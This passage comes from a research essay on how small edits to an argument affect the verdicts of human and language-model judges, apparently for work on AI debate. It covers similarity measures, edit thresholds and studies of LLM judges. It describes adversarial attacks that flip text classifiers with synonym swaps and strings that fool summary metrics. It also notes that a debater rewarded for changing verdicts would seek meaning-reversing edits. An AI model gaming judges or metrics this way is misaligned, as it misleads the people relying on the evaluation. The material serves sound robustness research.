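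Multiplying the odds can give three different edits the same score, which hides the differences an experimenter most needs to know about. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities.

| Edit to S1 | Original entails edit | Edit entails original | Product of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "of 400 patients" | 0.98 | 0.10 | 5.4 |
| Add a detail the original lacks | 0.10 | 0.98 | 5.4 |
| Reword it loosely | 0.70 | 0.70 | 5.4 |

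As with paraphrases, one-way entailment limits which way a coherent judge's probability can move. The experimenter can predict that direction from the two separate numbers, but not from their product, average or minimum. Khobragade and colleagues noticed the problem in their results, where pairs with entailment in only one direction got low scores. In most of these pairs, one text was more general than the other.

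The experimenter should also record the probability of contradiction. "Found higher pressure" and "enrolled patients from three cities" may both get low entailment scores against S1, but only the first contradicts it.

These classifiers can fail badly on unfamiliar text. Frias tried one in place of the cosine in the alarm program, and it had an AUC of 0.83 on one set of instructions but only 0.53 on a separately written set. The second set was small, and the plausible range for that AUC was 0.36 to 0.71. Negation may be part of the problem, since earlier research that Frias cites found so few negations in the standard tests that a model can ignore them and still score well. Mu describes a dispute over whether entailment should cover only what a sentence means or also what a speaker would normally imply by it. A classifier trained on the broader view might treat "A trial found lower pressure"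 as entailing that no other trial failed, which is the inference that makes a half-truth misleading.

### Comparing claims and how they support each other

The measures so far treat an argument as a string of text. Others compare its premises and conclusion separately. Amgoud and David (2018), in *Measuring Similarity between Logical Arguments*, extended the test for equivalent arguments, which allows only yes or no, to a score between 0 and 1. If the two arguments have a and b premises, and c of those premises are logically equivalent across the two, the similarity of their premises is

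c / (a + b − c).

The similarity of the conclusions is the number of possible cases in which both are true, divided by the number in which at least one is. The total similarity is an average of the two parts, weighted by σ and 1 − σ.

Suppose two arguments have the same premises, but one concludes that a drug lowers blood pressure and the other that it lowers blood pressure and pulse. There are two cases in which at least one conclusion is true, and both are true in one of them, so the conclusions get a similarity score of 0.5. The identical premises get 1. With premises and conclusions weighted equally (σ = 0.5), the total is 0.75. Amgoud and David prove that only equivalent arguments score 1 and that sharing more premises or more consequences raises the score. Their measure is symmetric, so it doesn't show which argument has the stronger conclusion.

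It also treats each premise as either the same or different. The argument from S1 and S2 to the drug claim needs a third premise, "If S1 and S2 are true, the drug lowers blood pressure," because the premises of a formal argument must entail its conclusion. Deleting "of 400 patients" from S1 also changes this linking premise, so only S2 stays the same. The premises then score 1/(3 + 3 − 1) = 0.2, and the total is 0.6. Replacing S1 with a claim about a completely different study would also give 0.6.

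Similarity measures can also miss a resemblance when a premise contains something the conclusion doesn't need. An argument from "p and r" to p and an argument from p to p have no equivalent premises, so their premises score 0, even though Amgoud and David describe the arguments as quite similar. *Similarity Measures between Arguments Revisited* identifies such useless information as a source of inaccurate scores and proposes removing it before comparing the arguments.

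Because ordinary text isn't divided into formal premises, Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, use a language model to extract the conclusion and then the premises, and to break the conclusion into its logical parts. An entailment classifier checks which claims are equivalent. They then compute similarity scores with a formula much like Amgoud and David's, and use these scores to derive an embedding for each argument.

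The embeddings were tested by training simple classifiers on 1,137 arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies. A small neural network had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.88 with these embeddings and 0.87 with those from an OpenAI model. With some other classifiers the gap was wider, such as 0.87 to 0.78. These results show that the embeddings are useful for sorting arguments, but not that the similarity score for a single edit is right. The mathematical guarantees depend on correct extraction. If the language model changes "may" to "does" while extracting a premise, the comparison could miss an edit or find one that isn't there.

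*Explainable Unsupervised Argument Similarity Rating with Abstract Meaning Representation and Conclusion Generation* (Opitz, Heinisch and colleagues, 2021) compares meaning graphs instead. A program turns each text into a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links show how the concepts relate, such as what causes what. Another program finds the best alignment between two graphs and calculates an F1 score from the elements that match. Unlike a single cosine score, the alignment shows which parts of the arguments correspond.

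Their example of swapped roles changes "alcohol leads to depression" to "depression leads to alcohol". In simplified form, each sentence's graph has three concepts (alcohol, cause and depression) and two roles. After the swap, the three concepts still match but the two roles don't, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Negating the sentence adds one element and leaves the other five in place, for a score of 0.91. At least in this simplified version, a swap therefore lowers the graph similarity score much more than a negation does.

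Opitz and colleagues tested their measures on 3,596 argument pairs that people had rated for similarity. The best measure had an average F1 of 68.7 out of 100, compared with 66.2 for the best older method and 78.3 for people. That measure compared conclusions that a language model had drawn from each argument, and it gave concepts three times the usual weight. This weighting would raise the score for the swapped sentence from 0.6 to 0.82. A version that emphasized roles beat random guessing but did worse than all the older methods, including a simple word count.

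The human ratings explain this, since their correlation with overlap in concepts was 0.49, but only 0.04 with overlap in negation. Opitz and colleagues suggest that negation may matter more than this figure indicates, because the graphs don't mark negation when a writer uses an opposite word instead of "not". Even so, people who rate the similarity of arguments seem to judge mainly what the arguments are about, so tuning a measure to match such ratings could make it worse at detecting reversals. In one collection of 6,000 argument pairs, however, the ratings cover the way of reasoning as well as the claim, according to *Sentence Similarity Based on Contexts* (2021).

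### Asking a language model for a rating

An experimenter can also ask a language model to rate the similarity of two texts. No formula defines the rating, and its meaning depends on the prompt and the model. Heldring and Torres asked GPT-4o-mini to score how much the logic of one argument overlapped with that of two others. The model scored an argument on a different topic, which shared only the abstract idea of necessity, higher than one on the same topic that the researchers considered clearly more similar.

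That is a single example from a small model. Newer models may do better, and a narrower question may also help. In the earlier study of scientific paraphrases, a model that judged only which text sounded more certain agreed well with the average human opinion. An experimenter could ask a model to list every fact that an edit adds, removes or changes, and then check the list against the text. But if the same model later judges the debate, it may miss the same changes there that it missed when making the list.

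### Edits that fool the measure itself

Researchers who attack text classifiers look for small edits that change a classifier's answer, and they often use a similarity measure to filter out edits that change the meaning. If the measure misses such an edit, the classifier's new answer may be correct. Morris calls the missed edit a second-order adversarial example because it exposes an error in the similarity measure, not necessarily in the classifier.

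In one of Morris's examples, "Two men are sitting down" becomes "Two women are standing down." The Universal Sentence Encoder gives the pair a cosine similarity of 0.93. A classifier compared each sentence with a text describing two bearded men sitting side by side. It correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, but a typical attack would have counted the change as a mistake.

To find more cases, Morris wrote a program that replaced at least three words with their opposites and searched for combinations that kept the similarity score high. Morris then compared how often this attack succeeded with how often an ordinary synonym attack fooled a classifier. At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often. Morris used these success rates to rate each measure from 0 for a useless filter to 1 for a perfect one. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between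 0.38 and 0.73, depending on the classifier and dataset, and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59. The encoder did better in all nine comparisons, although BERTScore had done better on the scrambled sentences. Morris suggests that BERTScore may be better for changes of one or two words and the encoder for larger ones.

Mu attacked measures that score summaries. A program produced strings that weren't summaries but scored competitively, sometimes higher than the best summarization systems.

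Even rare errors of this kind can distort an experiment on judges. Suppose 1,000 edits pass the similarity filter, and 20 of them are reversals. If judges change their verdict on 2% of the 980 harmless edits and 90% of the reversals, they change it on about 20 harmless edits and 18 reversals. The filter is right about 98% of the edits, but almost half of the apparent cases of fragility are correct responses to a changed argument. A debater rewarded for changing verdicts while staying within a similarity limit would have a reason to find more reversals. The edits that change a verdict therefore need the most careful human checking.

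### Which measure registers which edit

In the table, "measured" marks results from the tests above, and "inferred" marks what follows from a measure's formula or from how it works.

| Measure | Paraphrase | Logical equivalence | Omission | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance and n-grams | Often scores it as a large change (measured) | Same problem if the wording changes (inferred) | Registers how much text is gone, not how much it mattered (inferred) | Registers added or moved words, but not italics (inferred) |
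| BERTScore | Scores many as close, but also many scrambled sentences (measured) | Unreliable, since it has no check on logic (inferred) | Registers it, with direction if precision and recall stay separate (inferred) | Registers added words weakly (inferred) |
| Cosine of embeddings | Agrees well with human ratings overall, but can put reversals closer (measured) | Unreliable for the same reason (inferred) | No better than chance for dropped conditions (measured), and no direction (inferred) | Registers it weakly, if at all (inferred) |
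| Entailment in both directions | Works on some texts, close to chance on one new set (measured) | High in both directions if the classifier follows the logic (inferred) | Registers it, with direction (inferred) | Usually misses it, unless the content changes too (inferred) |
| Extracted claims and support links | Scores it as close if extraction is accurate (inferred) | Scores it as identical (proved for formal arguments, inferred for text) | Registers a dropped subclaim, but may treat a dropped detail as a new premise (inferred) | Usually misses it (inferred) |
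| Language-model rating | Depends on the prompt (inferred) | Can reward a shared theme over shared logic (measured in one example) | Can register it if the prompt asks for missing facts (inferred) | Can register it if the prompt asks about emphasis (inferred) |

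## Building a neighborhood and setting its threshold

No single measure handles all four kinds of edit, so an experimenter has to combine several. One way is to define a perturbation neighborhood, the set of edited versions that the experiment counts as close to the original. For a text t, the neighborhood is

N(t) = {t′ : s(t, t′) ≥ τ, and t′ passes every further check}.

Here s is a similarity score and τ (tau) is the threshold, the lowest score at which an edit is included in the neighborhood. The checks are yes-or-no tests, such as whether t′ entails t or keeps every number in t.

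Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, use a general version with several distances, each with its own upper limit. For text, they required the two versions to have similar average word vectors and to be about equally likely under a language model. For DNA, they needed no such limits, because DNA encodes proteins in three-letter units and some different units encode the same building block. Swapping one of these units for its equivalent leaves the protein unchanged, so they gave that edit distance 0 and every other edit infinite distance. When they searched for harmful swaps of this kind, a gene classifier's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 8.9%, and a changed protein can't explain the drop. Text has no equivalent code, and the closest substitute, logical equivalence, excludes most paraphrases.

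### Drawing a region around a text

An experimenter could define the neighborhood as a region around the text's embedding. The idea comes from work on images, where every point near a picture is also a picture. Software can sometimes prove that a classifier gives the same answer at every point in such a region.

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) tried this with text. One of their classifiers recognized questions about whether the user was talking to a machine, and another recognized medical questions. They drew a small cube around the embedding of each such question and tried to prove that the classifier gave the same answer everywhere inside it.

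Casadio and colleagues call this difficulty the embedding gap. Most points in a cube are not the embedding of any sentence, so a proof can cover infinitely many points but only one sentence, the original. A region can also contain sentences with a different meaning. When they asked a language model to reword a question about whether the user was chatting to a human, one result asked whether "you" enjoy conversation. If the embedding of that sentence falls inside the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat it as a question about being human.

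They measured verifiability, the share of regions for which the proof succeeds. They also measured generalizability, the share of newly generated edits, from typos to rewordings, that fall inside at least one region.

| Region around each question | Machine questions: verifiability | Machine questions: generalizability | Medical questions: verifiability | Medical questions: generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
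| Cube extending 0.005 each way | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube extending 0.05 each way | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box fitted to generated edits | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes were easy to verify but contained almost no edits (10 of 11,209 for the medical questions). For the boxes in the last row, Casadio and colleagues first generated edits of each question, then drew a box around their embeddings. For the machine questions, the boxes had about the same volume as the larger cubes but did better on both measures, so their shape must have helped. The comparison somewhat favors the boxes, because they were built from the same kinds of edits as the test used. A more precise verifier raised the boxes' verifiability to 11.69% and 61.57%, and training the classifiers on such regions raised it further.

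At most 3 out of 3,400 regions contained sentences from the wrong category, but the categories were broad. "A trial found lower pressure" and "A trial found higher pressure" are both medical statements, so a region containing both would count as having no error.

Regions of embedding space are of little use for experiments on people, who read sentences rather than points, and no software can prove how a person will answer. Most language-model judges are also too large to verify. Casadio and colleagues put the limit of the best verifier at tens of millions of parameters, and even BERT, a small language model from 2018, has about 110 million. Their boxes still suggest that it is better to build a neighborhood from actual edits than from a radius.

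### Generating edits and filtering them

In the other construction, a person or program writes candidate edits without defining a region, and filters remove the unsuitable ones. The attacks on text classifiers in the previous section work this way, often by swapping in synonyms.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked whether such edits deserved to count as small. They proposed four constraints:

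- Semantics: the meaning stays the same.
- Grammaticality: the edit adds no grammatical errors.
- Overlap: the two texts stay close letter by letter.
- Non-suspicion: a reader would not suspect that anyone had altered the text.

An attack may need only some of these. Deliberate misspellings break the second but can satisfy the first.

Two leading attacks preserved meaning poorly. Raters saw each original beside its edited version and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the other attack. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike."

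Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds at which raters would on average give at least a 4. They used ratings of word pairs to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between a word and its replacement. Keeping that minimum, they generated edits at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, had ten people rate each of 100 edits per threshold, and chose 0.98. They also added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against a BERT classifier fell by 71.1 to 87.9 percentage points, from 85–95% to 5–15%.

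Most of the apparent fragility therefore depended on edits outside the stricter neighborhood. Some of those edits may still have preserved the meaning, because a strict filter removes good edits too. The word threshold contributed more to the drop than the sentence threshold of 0.98. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the attack succeeded 5.3% of the time with all the filters, 22.9% without the sentence threshold and 74.6% without the word threshold.

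An average rating of 4 also doesn't guarantee that every edit kept the meaning. If three quarters of the edits got a 5 and the rest got a 1, the average would be 4 even though a quarter of the edits had changed the meaning. The 0.98 figure applies to one BERT-based encoder and to edits that replace a few words. Even a faithful full rewording usually scores lower.

The same experiments show why researchers need to use matching neighborhoods when they compare results. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than its rival, but it used looser filters. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods with the same filters, the rival's method succeeded slightly more often.

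### What to ask the raters

Morris and colleagues hired raters on the website Mechanical Turk, which has a ready-made survey form for rating how similar two texts are. They instead asked whether an edit preserved the meaning, because they found that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. S1 and its reversal share 11 of 12 words, so a rater could reasonably call them very similar, but no careful rater would say that changing "lower" to "higher" preserves the meaning.

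Michel and colleagues also ask about similarity, but specifically similarity of meaning, and they define each of the six levels. The table gives their scale, slightly shortened and applied to S1.

| Score | Definition | Possible edit of S1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Completely different, or one sentence is meaningless | The clinic closes at noon. |
| 1 | Same topic, different meaning | A trial of 400 patients found higher pressure in the treated group. |
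| 2 | Some key information differs | A trial of 400 patients found a lower pulse in the treated group. |
| 3 | Key information matches, details differ | A trial found lower pressure in the treated group. |
| 4 | Essentially the same meaning, some unnatural wording | A trial of 400 patients discovered lower pressure inside the treated group. |
| 5 | Essentially the same meaning, both well written | In a trial of 400 patients, the treated group had lower pressure. |

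Raters could disagree about some of these ratings, for instance whether a reversal belongs at 1 or 2, but a cutoff of 4 would exclude it either way. That cutoff would also exclude the omission at level 3, so an experimenter who wants to study omissions needs a separate neighborhood for them. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in how natural the wording is. Like cosine similarity, the scale doesn't measure the direction of an edit.

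### Later thresholds

More recent calibrations have not settled on one number. *SPARTA* (2025) reports testing cosine thresholds for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much newer embedding model, on an annotated set of paraphrases. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.825 tied for the best F1, at 0.749, and the researchers used 0.825. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.80, which represents a human rating of 4 out of 5 rather than a cosine similarity. The researchers used such ratings to check a language model that decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

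A threshold set for one embedding model can't simply be reused with another, even if the measure is the same. In Casadio and colleagues' tests, a language model reworded the machine questions, and 67% of the rewordings passed a cosine threshold of 0.6 with one embedding model and 82% with another. For the medical questions, at least 90% passed with every embedding model, but two people who rated a sample of 50 gave only about half of them the top score for having the same meaning.

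The right threshold also depends on the kind of edit. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected human annotations of 4,452 machine-written paraphrases and set their filters to match those judgments as closely as possible. The filters checked whether each paraphrase followed its instructions, kept the meaning and sounded natural. Of the paraphrases that passed, people accepted 93% of those written in a more formal style, 67% of those that used synonyms and 43% of those that switched between active and passive voice. Some of the voice edits failed only because the model had also changed other words. When no paraphrase passed, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence. A judge experiment shouldn't do this, because every unedited text would count as stable.

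Several of these projects chose the threshold with the best F1, which gives equal weight to precision and recall. For an experiment on judges, precision matters more. Rejecting a good edit only means writing another one, but accepting a bad edit can make a sound judge look fragile. Michel and colleagues report that 90% of the French pairs with a human score of 4 or 5 had a chrF score above 78 out of 100. That figure measures recall, but an experimenter choosing a threshold most needs to know the precision, which is the share of pairs above 78 that were good.

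In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to reword test questions and filtered the results without a cosine threshold. They discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, which reverses the usual overlap constraint and removes near-copies. The same model then checked whether each version asked for exactly the same information, and a separate classifier had to find entailment in both directions with a score of at least 0.75. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that the questions were the same in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Test questions are short and usually have one right answer, so the method may work less well on arguments.

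### Drift

A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11.5 degrees. If an experimenter edits a text repeatedly and compares each version only with the one before it, the angles can add up. In the worst case, where every step goes in the same direction, the total reaches about 23 degrees after two steps, a cosine of 0.92, and about 115 degrees after ten, a cosine of −0.42. If each step went in a random direction, the cosines would multiply on average and ten steps would give 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, but a debater looking for persuasive wording would not move at random.

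Small changes in wording can also add up. "Lower pressure" can become "somewhat lower pressure", then "slightly lower pressure", then "barely lower pressure" and finally "hardly any difference in pressure". Each version is close to the previous one, but the last almost denies the first.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) applies similar reasoning to synonym attacks. The researchers had people rate individual word swaps and used the ratings to estimate how often every swap in a successful attack was acceptable. They concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks failed to preserve the meaning. The estimate treats the swaps as independent, which they aren't, but it shows how the risk of an unacceptable swap grows with the number of swaps. If each swap has a 90% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all ten swaps in an attack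 are acceptable is only 35%.

Comparing every version with the original text keeps drift within the threshold, though two edits of one original can still be 23 degrees apart. If different groups of judges read the two edits, the experimenter should also compare those edits with each other.

### Typical wordings and the worst wording

Once the neighborhood is fixed, there are two ways to measure how much a judge's probability p changes within it. The average case is the mean of |p(t′) − p(t)| over edits drawn at random, and the worst case is the maximum over all edits. The two can differ greatly. In Kuleshov and colleagues' tests, a spam filter's accuracy was 99.1% on the original messages and 98.6% after random word substitutions, but 39.8% when an algorithm searched for the most damaging substitutions. People could still classify the altered messages about as well as the originals, but some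 of the substitutions, such as "recognized" for "accepted", would matter in an argument.

Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Faghih and colleagues gave their reworded questions to 13 language models. A model's average accuracy across the wordings was usually within about five points of its accuracy on the originals. Yet for some models and datasets, up to 47% of the questions got conflicting results across wordings.

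Both measures have weaknesses. The average depends on which edits the generator tends to write, so a generator that mostly moves commas will make any judge look stable. The worst case is very sensitive to errors in the filter. Suppose each question has ten rewordings and 2% of all rewordings change the meaning. If the errors are independent, about 18% of the questions have at least one faulty rewording. With an error rate of 8%, the figure is 57%. If judges must give the same answer to all ten, a judge who reads correctly would fail many of those questions.

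With human judges, noise adds to the problem. Suppose 20 people read each of 50 harmless wordings, and the probabilities they assign have a standard deviation of 0.2. The average for each wording then has a standard error of about 0.045, and the highest of the 50 averages will typically be about 0.10 too high by chance. An experimenter who finds a wording that seems to sway judges should therefore test it on new people before reporting it.

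An experimenter who tests only one original, however thoroughly, learns little about the arguments next to it. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that other researchers had trained to withstand synonym swaps. For about 96% of the test sentences, they could change one or two words to get a nearby sentence where a synonym swap, such as "movie" for "film", changed the classifier's answer. The nearby sentence could differ in meaning from the original, because they compared only the classifier's answers to the nearby sentence before and after the swap. In the drug argument, an experimenter could do the same by testing paraphrases of S1 with the number of patients set to 300 as well as 400.

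### Stability by definition

An experimenter could guarantee a reassuring result by admitting only edits that barely change the verdict. If N(t) includes only edits with |p(t′) − p(t)| ≤ 0.05, then none of them can move the judge by more than 0.05. That result follows from how the edits were chosen, so we learn nothing about the judge from it.

Few people would openly discard edits because they change the verdict, but it can happen by accident. If the same language model filters the edits and judges the debate, it may reject the very edits that would change its verdict. It can also happen after the results are in, when researchers naturally recheck the edits that changed a verdict and will find that some of them changed the meaning. If they remove only those, the judge looks more stable than she is, because edits that changed the meaning but not her verdict still count as evidence of stability.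 Raters should check a sample of the other edits just as carefully, without knowing which ones changed the verdict.

Michel and colleagues avoid the circularity by scoring the input and output separately. For translation, they count an attack as successful if the translation loses more of its quality than the source text loses of its meaning. This works less well for a yes-or-no verdict, because a flipped verdict counts as a complete loss, so almost any edit that flips it would succeed, even one that reverses the argument. The edit therefore needs a separate limit.

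One independent standard is a panel of experts who don't judge the debate and say only whether each version entails the other. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) similarly counts an attack as successful only if ordinary human raters agree that the meaning survived. But raters can disagree. When Casadio and colleagues asked two people whether edited questions still belonged to the same category, their agreement scored only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Experts and lay judges can also differ over phrases such as "the people who got the drug".

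An experimenter can also compare participants' reactions with those of a better-informed reference judge. The judge and the participants each give a probability for every version of the argument. If an edit lowers the judge's probability by 0.10 and the participants' by 0.12, the participants' reaction was about right. If the judge's probability stays the same and theirs falls by 0.12, something other than the content may have moved them.

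But a reference judge can know too much. An expert who has read the full trial report knows that the groups started at the same pressure, so changing "lower pressure" to "pressure fell more" doesn't affect her answer. The lay judge in the earlier example didn't know this, so her drop from 0.95 to 0.86 was reasonable. The expert would also believe in the drug without the words "of 400 patients", since she already knows the size of the trial. Her probabilities show whether an edit has changed the truth of a claim, which is what the theory's correct answers depend on. To find out whether a lay judge reacted reasonably, the experimenter needs a reference judge who reads more carefully but has the same information as the lay judge.

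### The procedure applied to the drug argument

These methods work best in sequence, starting with the ones that take the least effort. The experimenter should fix every threshold before any judge sees the text. She first generates many candidate edits, labeled by kind, and then tests whether the original and each edited version entail each other. Software can screen thousands of candidates, and people with the same background as the judges can check the ones that remain. The table shows what should happen to some of the edits from earlier sections if the filters work.

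| Edited version | Original entails edit | Edit entails original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: In a trial of 400 patients, the treated group had lower pressure. | Yes | Yes | Keep as a paraphrase |
| S1: In a 400-patient trial, the people who got the drug had lower blood pressure. | Yes for lay readers | Yes for lay readers | Keep for lay judges only |
| S1: A trial of 400 patients found that pressure fell more in the treated group. | No | No | Reject, unless the text says the groups started level |
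| S1: A trial found lower pressure in the treated group. | Yes | No | Move to the set of omissions |
| S1: A trial of 400 patients found higher pressure in the treated group. | No | No | Reject |
| S1 and S3 joined by "because" | No | Yes | Reject |
| S3: Crucially, the drug blocks a receptor that tightens blood vessels. | Yes | Yes | Move to the set of emphasis edits |

Next, she compares the subclaims one by one and checks that any two are still enough for the conclusion. This check would also catch the merged version of S1 and S3 if the entailment test had missed it. For the "Crucially" edit, she should also ask readers which subclaims they think the conclusion needs.

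A first group of judges then gives probabilities for the subclaims, with different people reading the original and the edit. Suppose she will accept a shift of at most 0.05 in any subclaim. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, she needs about 123 people per version to estimate the shift with a 95% margin of error of 0.05. Recruiting that many people for thousands of edits is too expensive, so she uses this step only for a short list.

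Finally, a second group reads the whole argument in one version or the other and gives a probability for the drug claim. Suppose the first group's average for S1 fell from 0.90 to 0.88 after the edit, while S2 and S3 stayed at 0.90. If the subclaims are independent, the two-out-of-three rule predicts that the drug claim's probability will fall from 0.972 to 0.968. If the second group's average is 0.10 lower for the edited version, the shift in S1 is far too small to explain the drop under that rule. The edit must have affected how people combined the subclaims or their general impression of the argument.

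The experimenter avoids circularity in this last comparison by selecting edits by their effect on the subclaims and measuring their effect on the conclusion. In a recursive debate that ends with S1, however, the probability of S1 is itself the verdict. Using new judges would remove the effects of chance, but if the first group's answers had decided which edits to keep, the second group would look stable simply because it resembles the first. The experimenter therefore has to choose the edits here using the entailment ratings or a reference judge instead of the first group.

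## What judge experiments have counted as a small change

Most recent experiments on how wording affects judges have used language models as the judges, and many reworded the question rather than the argument. For example, an experimenter might ask a judge either "Is S1 true?" or "Is S1 accurate?" without changing S1. This tests whether the verdict depends on the question's wording. It doesn't perturb the argument, which would require editing S1 or something else the judge has to evaluate.

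### Rewording the judge's instructions

The largest of these experiments varied the judge's instructions and kept the item being judged the same. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 language models 880 items to judge, each under two differently worded instructions. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" became "Is the following statement accurate?"

Models sometimes answer the same prompt differently, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also sent prompts again unchanged. The drop due to rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on the same prompt minus its agreement across the two wordings. When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries, it repeated its rating 99.8% of the time under the same instruction and 79.2% under a reworded one, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. The table gives the average drop for each task, excluding judges that agreed with themselves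 less than 90% of the time.

| Task | What the judge decides | Judges counted | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better | 20 | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | 24 | 3.4 points |

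Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss under 2 points as too small to matter in practice. After they accounted for how models from the same company tend to behave alike, only coherence and factuality clearly exceeded that limit. Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to give inconsistent ratings. When they merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low, the loss on coherence fell to 7.4 points.

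They leave out the inconsistent judges because subtracting one agreement rate from the other can make such a judge look stable. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on 63.0% of the coherence items under the same instruction and 62.8% under different ones. The difference is almost zero only because the judge already disagreed with itself so often under the same instruction.

The measure also understates small changes in probability. Suppose a judge says yes 90% of the time under one wording and 80% under another. Two answers to the same wording match 82% of the time under the first wording and 68% under the second, an average of 75%. Answers to different wordings match 74% of the time. The measured loss is therefore 1 point, although the judge's probability of saying yes changed by 10 points. So these losses can't be compared directly with the ε in the definition of stability.

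A program confirmed that the two instructions in each pair allowed the same answers and that neither reversed yes and no. But no person or independent model rated whether the instructions in the 40 pairs asked for the same judgment, and a judge might apply a slightly different standard for "factually correct" than for "accurate". In an earlier version of the benchmark, which the researchers withdrew after review, one instruction did reverse yes and no, and this made every judge look less consistent.

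Other papers define a small change differently. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), a model checks whether each reworded instruction keeps the intent, constraints and meaning of the original, with no requirement added or removed. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) counts only typos, line breaks and synonyms as minimal. It treats a fully reworded instruction as a new measuring instrument, which would exclude most of the edits in *JudgeSense*.

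Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use different changes to predict when a panel of model judges will be wrong. Five models chose the better of two responses on two benchmarks, with 419 and 200 items. The six conditions combined both orders of the responses with three kinds of instruction (standard criteria, strict criteria, or checking the evidence first). The task and the responses stayed the same, so these aren't perturbations of an argument either.

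Swapping the order of the responses should not change a good judge's verdict, but stricter criteria might. One task requires an eight-character password, and one of the two responses has ten characters. Under the strict criteria, a response with any material error should lose. A judge who picks the longer password under the standard criteria and the correct one under the strict criteria is following instructions, so a different verdict when the criteria change is not always a sign of fragility.

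Ba and colleagues measure the effect of each condition in log-odds and separate the shift shared by the whole panel from that particular to one judge. A shared shift of 0.5 would move a probability from 0.50 to 0.62, but from 0.95 only to 0.97. Their sensitivity score is therefore highest where a typical shift could change the probability most. The score is estimated from the fitted model, not counted from flipped verdicts.

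Judges can agree on one version of a question and still change their answers on another. On one item from a third benchmark, which varied only the order, every judge chose the same response, yet the item ranked at the top for sensitivity, and human voters had preferred the other response. Ba and colleagues combine sensitivity, the judges' uncertainty and their disagreement with each other into a single risk score. On the 419-item benchmark, the panel was wrong on 37.1% of test items overall and on 23.8% of the half with the lowest risk scores. Sensitivity may not account for much of that improvement, since the score also uses the other two measures.

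### Rewording the material itself

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, edited the text being judged. Their judges read a 30-step log of an AI agent playing a text game and had to name the step where the agent went wrong. In one log, the agent decides that a book is ready to be put away, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. Xu and Gao had another model paraphrase the agent's reasoning at the faulty step in 285 such logs. As a control, they did the same to the preceding step.

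The paraphrasing model saw only the passage it was rewriting, so it couldn't adjust the wording to the rest of the log. Xu and Gao checked 60 of the rewrites by hand. They rated 56 as equivalent to the original and 4 as slightly different, and found no material change in meaning. GPT-4.1 approved 569 of the 570 rewrites, but Xu and Gao don't count this as an independent check because GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges.

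Neither judge's accuracy changed detectably after the paraphrase, though many individual answers changed. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 174 logs (61.1%) before the paraphrase and 178 (62.5%) after it. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 167 logs before and 168 after.

| Judge | Step reworded | Same answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Faulty step | 241 | 12 | 16 | +4 |
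| GPT-4.1 | Step before | 248 | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Faulty step | 239 | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Step before | 239 | 11 | 10 | −1 |

A change in accuracy reflects only the difbetween the number of answers that became correct and the number that became wrong. After the faulty step was reworded, GPT-4.1 lost 12 correct answers and gained 16, so its score rose by 4 out of 285, or 1.4 points. If each of those 28 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. The 28 changes are almost 10% of the logs. In another 16 logs, GPT-4.1 replaced one wrong answer with another, so it changed its answer in 44 logs, about 15% of the total.

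Changes in meaning probably don't explain most of the 44 changes. If 4 rewrites in 60 differ slightly in meaning from the original, about 19 of 285 would, which is less than half of 44 even if all of them changed the answer. The judge's own inconsistency might explain more, but the test doesn't include the control that *JudgeSense* provides, a second run on the unchanged logs. Both judges ran at temperature zero, which is meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible, but so did the DeepSeek model that agreed with itself only 63% of the time. So we can't say how many of the 44 changes were due to the paraphrase.

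Flips that cancel out may not matter much to someone comparing models on a benchmark. They matter more in a recursive debate, where the judge's verdict on one subclaim settles the outcome. If a debater loses because of the wording, another debater's win for the same reason doesn't correct that result.

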